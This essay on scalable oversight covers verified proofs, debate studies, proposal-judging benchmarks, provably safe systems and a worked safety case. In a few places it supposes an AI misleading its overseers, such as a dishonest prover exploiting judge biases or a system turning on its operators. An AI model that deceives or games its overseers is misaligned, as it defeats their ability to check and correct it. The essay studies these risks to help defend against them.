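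Which side is right depends on what the overseer has to decide. Suppose an AI proves that a control program can never open two valves at once. An operator who wants to run the program only needs to know that the theorem holds. An engineer who later replaces a valve will also want to know which assumptions the system's safety depended on and whether the new valve meets them. The kernel checked only the old design, and a proof that nobody understands gives her little help with the new one. She can ask for a new proof, but if the prover fails to find one, she may not know what to change.

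The work of understanding a proof can also come after mathematicians are certain it is correct. By the end of November, Rubinstein had written a 45-page outline of the shortened Riemann proof, and another mathematician had produced a 73-page account that lists the steps taken on trust. Both used AI to draft their documents. McBurnett adds that the company Axiom had extended the method to many other number systems, although its result still depends on three published theorems. Mathematicians did not need any of this work to believe the theorem.

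Zador suggests in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that people feel they understand something when they can compress it enough to run it in their heads. If so, cutting the proof to 76,000 lines helped, but nobody can hold that many in mind at once, and the remaining work is to find the few ideas that generate them.

### Dividing the reading among many people

If a proof is too long for one reader, many people could share it. For example, a thousand experts could each check a thousand lines of a million-line formal proof. At a minute per line, each expert would need about 17 hours. At a thousand lines per reader, the original Riemann proof would need more than 17,000 readers, and the compact version would need 76.

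These readers would add little evidence that the theorem is true, because the kernel has already checked every inference in every piece. They would read to learn what the argument means, which is hard to see from one piece. According to Jay, the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest built the tools it needed. So about fourteen out of fifteen readers would study how a tool was built without seeing what it was for.

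They would also keep running into unfamiliar mathematics. Zador sorted the proof's files by field and found that its steps covered 12 fields, and that 29% of the links between steps joined two different fields. These figures are rough, because Zador, who isn't a mathematician, had the files sorted automatically by their names and contents. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports a similar attempt, in which the classifier agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time.

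Nobody has tried to divide up a machine-checked proof of this size this way, but about ninety people divided up a rival proof written by a human. On the day of Alpöge's release, news spread of a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. The volunteers and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, by McBurnett's account. The proof came to about ten pages per person, so this part of the work divided well. But a long proof can contain hundreds of slips and still be repairable. The decisive discovery was that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Someone given only that page might have reported it as just another gap. To see how serious it was, the volunteers had to know what the other 939 pages depended on.

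Dividing a proof by subject should work better than cutting it every thousand lines. Taylor says a typical paper of over 100 pages in his field falls into five or six parts that hardly depend on one another, and he uses Lean to confirm each part before building on it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* splits that proof into fourteen components and links each to its source code. One expert could learn a component well enough to give the kind of talk Tao asks for, and another could explain how the fourteen fit together. Each would still have to trust the others' explanations, as mathematicians have always had to with results from outside their fields, but here a kernel has already checked that the components fit.

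## Tests on questions that have no formal statement

Nobody can state in a formal language like Lean that a research plan is good, that a government should adopt a policy, or that an AI system is safe enough to release, and overseers will mostly have to judge questions like these. Without a kernel to check the proof, an overseer has to rely on the four conditions as far as they still hold: she can judge every step, valid steps make a valid argument, the conclusion is the claim she cares about, and the work is feasible.

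Feasibility is the easiest condition to meet, because the case for a policy might have forty steps, while the Riemann proof has almost 1.5 million declarations. The conclusion can fail to match the claim even though nobody has to translate anything, because a word like "safe" can mean one thing in the evidence and another in the conclusion. The other two conditions are harder to meet. An overseer can look up or calculate some steps, but others require expertise she lacks, and the argument may be unsound even if every step is sound.

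Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for a person questioning an AI, but these require known limits on checking errors and a claim that is definitely true or false. In their example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference timetable has any conflicts. If it has 200 requirements and she tests one at random against fixed records, she knows that this weak check has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching a faulty timetable.

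Some tasks have much better checks. Suppose an AI claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with ten rows and ten columns. Computing the product directly takes 1,000 multiplications. The overseer can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes 100 multiplications and some addition, and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. Five such checks take 500 multiplications and miss a wrong answer at most one time in 32.

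Nobody has a comparable test for a policy. A reader can ask an AI to defend any premise of a tax proposal, and a good answer may reassure her, but she doesn't know how often the AI would defend a false premise equally well. A claim such as "this tax is wise" may not even be definitely true or false.

### Judges who lack the text and judges who lack the skill

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell when the judge is wrong. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked human judges hard reading-comprehension questions about passages the judges hadn't read. Two people who had read the passage argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short quotes from it. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong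 half the time, while the judge asks questions.

Khan and colleagues (2024) asked similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but used language models as debaters. Their baseline was a judge who answered without help or access to the text.

| Study | Judges | Debaters | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
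| Khan and colleagues | People | Language models | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker models | Language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

These judges lacked only the text of the story. They could follow an argument about it, and a debater who knew the decisive sentence could show it to them. An overseer of a more capable AI, however, may have all the documents and still not understand them.

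Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge hadn't seen the text. Results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. The support for debate is therefore much weaker in this second situation, which matters most for oversight.

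Debate did beat consultancy in all three studies, but the comparison was harsh on consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that the consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and that many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. If an assistant is instead right 95% of the time, a user who believes everything it says will be right more often than any group of judges in the table. Debate is more useful when the AI may have a reason to mislead the user.

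More recent evidence is mixed too. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploratory study by Ma and colleagues (2025) in which discussing graduate admissions decisions with a language model improved people's decisions and their sense of when to rely on the model. In a 2024 study of fact-checking, explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

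Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on two sets of very hard questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. One model defended an answer while another challenged it. With some pairs of models but not others, the answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest. When the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer, the second rejected most of its defences. No people took part, so the simulations can't show how often a human overseer would make mistakes.

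### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals have no answer key, so people can judge them only by opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as what research would help when a defence keeps scoring well in tests but fails against new attacks once it is in use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

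The researchers often disagreed. The table shows how often one researcher's preference matched that of researchers who hadn't joined the same discussion:

| Preferences counted | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

The final test uses only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart, so even the 77% comes from the easier choices. Across all the proposals, one researcher's preference predicted another's about as well as chance.

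The models did worse on the 92 pairs. Nineteen of them scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 highest. Its score may be partly luck. A model guessing at random would get 60% or more about once in 26 tries, and if nineteen models guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% about half the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored each proposal separately. The other eighteen models all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

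Baig and colleagues found two faults in how the models judged proposals. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on that. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If this figure and the model's overall score of 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. A dishonest prover could exploit the second fault by writing a poor proposal that answers its question neatly.

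In the comments on *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The scores also measure agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would work.

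Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

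This suggests that an overseer should look for a trial that could settle a claim before she tries to judge the argument for it, though it isn't a direct comparison with *TASTE*, which tested different models and asked them to judge proposals before anyone had run an experiment. Sometimes no safe trial exists. For example, she could only test whether a powerful system would turn on its operators by giving it the opportunity.

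### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to rely on human judgement as little as possible. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation. One proof checker they mention has only 300 lines of code. They therefore propose that an untrusted AI should supply a proof that each action it recommends meets a specification written by people. A trusted machine would carry out the action only if the proof passed, so the AI's motives wouldn't matter.

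They would build this rule into physical equipment. AI chips would run only programs that carried a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesis machines wouldn't operate without a proof of safety. A terrorist who wanted to make a virus would then have to get past a proof requirement at every stage, from designing it to spreading it by drone.

Producing such a program involves four tasks: discovering a method, specifying what the program must do, writing it, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the last two were the hard ones, and expected AI to take them over soon. The enormous Lean proofs of 2026 support that forecast. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI's help, and the main objection is to this part of their plan.

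A kernel can't check whether a specification describes the world correctly. A proof can show that a DNA synthesizer never makes any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. Proving that everything else it makes is safe for people would require a formal model of human biology, and the kernel would accept that model as a premise even if the model were wrong.

Computer hardware has the same problem. A proof about a program normally assumes that reading one part of memory leaves the rest unchanged. In 2014, researchers showed that on many memory chips, repeatedly reading one row could flip bits in the rows next to it, an effect now called Rowhammer. Proofs about programs running on those chips were still valid, but one of their premises was false.

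Specifications also get harder to write as they grow. If safety involves 20 separate concerns, 190 pairs of them might interact, and whoever writes the specification has to think of the pairs that matter.

One reply from supporters of proof is to start with narrower goals than safety in general. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which they consider quite easy to specify. That would be valuable, but even narrow specifications can leave out something important. By their account, the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have passed, even though the code was easy to guess.

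Another reply is to prove more, so that people have to trust less. Suppose an engineer proves that a program is correct, relying on a description of how its programming language behaves. If she also verifies the translation into machine code and the design of the processor, that description becomes an internal detail of a larger proof, which should fail if the description contains a harmful mistake. This removes many assumptions, but not those about physical parts, such as the assumption that a thermometer reads 80 degrees when the water is at 80 degrees.

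The best reply is that a proof with premises about the world is still useful. Engineers who don't use proofs rely on the same kinds of premises, usually without listing them all. A formal proof can reduce a safety case with thousands of steps to a short list of physical assumptions that people can test. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call their approach the only path that guarantees control of very capable AI. The guarantee would hold only if the assumptions were true and every powerful machine enforced the rules, including any machine that an AI built for itself.

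### Can understanding be factored?

People can't list assumptions they haven't thought of, which limits factored cognition as well as proof. The case for factored cognition starts from how people think. To multiply 13 by 24 in your head, you might work out 10 × 24 = 240 and 3 × 24 = 72, then add them to get 312. Choosing a present for a friend also involves smaller questions, such as what she likes and what she already owns. If all hard thinking is a series of small steps, perhaps many people could do one step each.

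But a person thinking alone chooses each question in light of the previous answers. Suppose each answer increases her understanding of a problem by 10%. After 20 questions she understands it about seven times as well as when she started, and after 200, about 190 million times as well. The numbers aren't realistic, but they illustrate why someone with time for only 20 questions may make little progress on a hard problem, even if other workers answer every question perfectly. She could ask them what to ask next, but finding the right questions may take most of the effort of solving a hard problem.

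Workers also have to put everything they learn into messages. A doctor who has seen a thousand rashes can tell a colleague what a particular rash is, but she can't pass on the ability to recognise the next one. She may also leave out a detail that seemed unimportant to her but would have changed the colleague's view of the case.

Checking avoids the first of these problems, since the prover chooses the steps. In an advanced proof about objects she has never heard of, a checker may still be able to confirm that

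x² + x + 1 = (x + ½)² + ¾,

and that this is positive for every real number x. It is therefore consistent to doubt that short-lived workers could solve hard problems together and still expect debate to work. But a debater can't give a judge years of experience, and the judge may also need to know things that no step mentions, as happened with Ought's film reviews.

### A safety argument in six steps

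Suppose an AI wants a control program to set the chlorine dose at a small American waterworks overnight, with no operator on site. It argues as follows:

| Step | Claim | How a non-expert could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pump can add at most 120 grams of chlorine an hour | Read the pump's data sheet |
| 2 | At least 40,000 litres of water an hour pass through the plant, so the dose can't exceed 3 milligrams per litre | Read the flow records and divide |
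| 3 | The legal limit is 4 milligrams per litre | Look it up |
| 4 | The program never stops the pump while water is flowing | Run a kernel on a formal proof |
| 5 | In 500 simulated nights the water always had enough chlorine, so it will have too little on fewer than one night in 1,000 | Read the log and use a statistics textbook |
| 6 | Too much chlorine and too little are the only dangers, so the plan is safe | She can't |

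Splitting the argument helps with step 5. If nothing goes wrong in 500 simulated nights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That is about two nights a year, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. A checker can find this error without knowing anything about chlorine, but she would probably need an engineer to judge whether the simulated nights resemble real ones.

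A second AI, acting as an opponent, could point out things she doesn't know. For example, chlorine disinfects less well in more alkaline water, so a dose that was high enough in the simulations might be too low after the water changes. She is unlikely to think of this herself, but if the opponent points it out, she can confirm it in a few minutes and ask whether the simulations allowed for it.

Step 2 shows how context can matter. Suppose the plant will halve its overnight flow next month while workers repair a water main. The dose could then reach 6 milligrams per litre, well above the limit. A checker with only last year's flow records would approve step 2, and the person who scheduled the repair might never see the argument. Lamport's format would help by making the minimum flow a separate step that needs its own justification. Someone would then have to ask how the AI knows what the flow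 will be next month, though that person might still not hear about the repair.

The prover could also split step 6 into a list of dangers, such as a dirty sensor, a power cut or a leaking chlorine tank, and argue that the plan deals with each one. A non-expert could judge many of these arguments separately. But the prover would also have to claim that there are no other dangers, and she could judge that no better than she could judge step 6.
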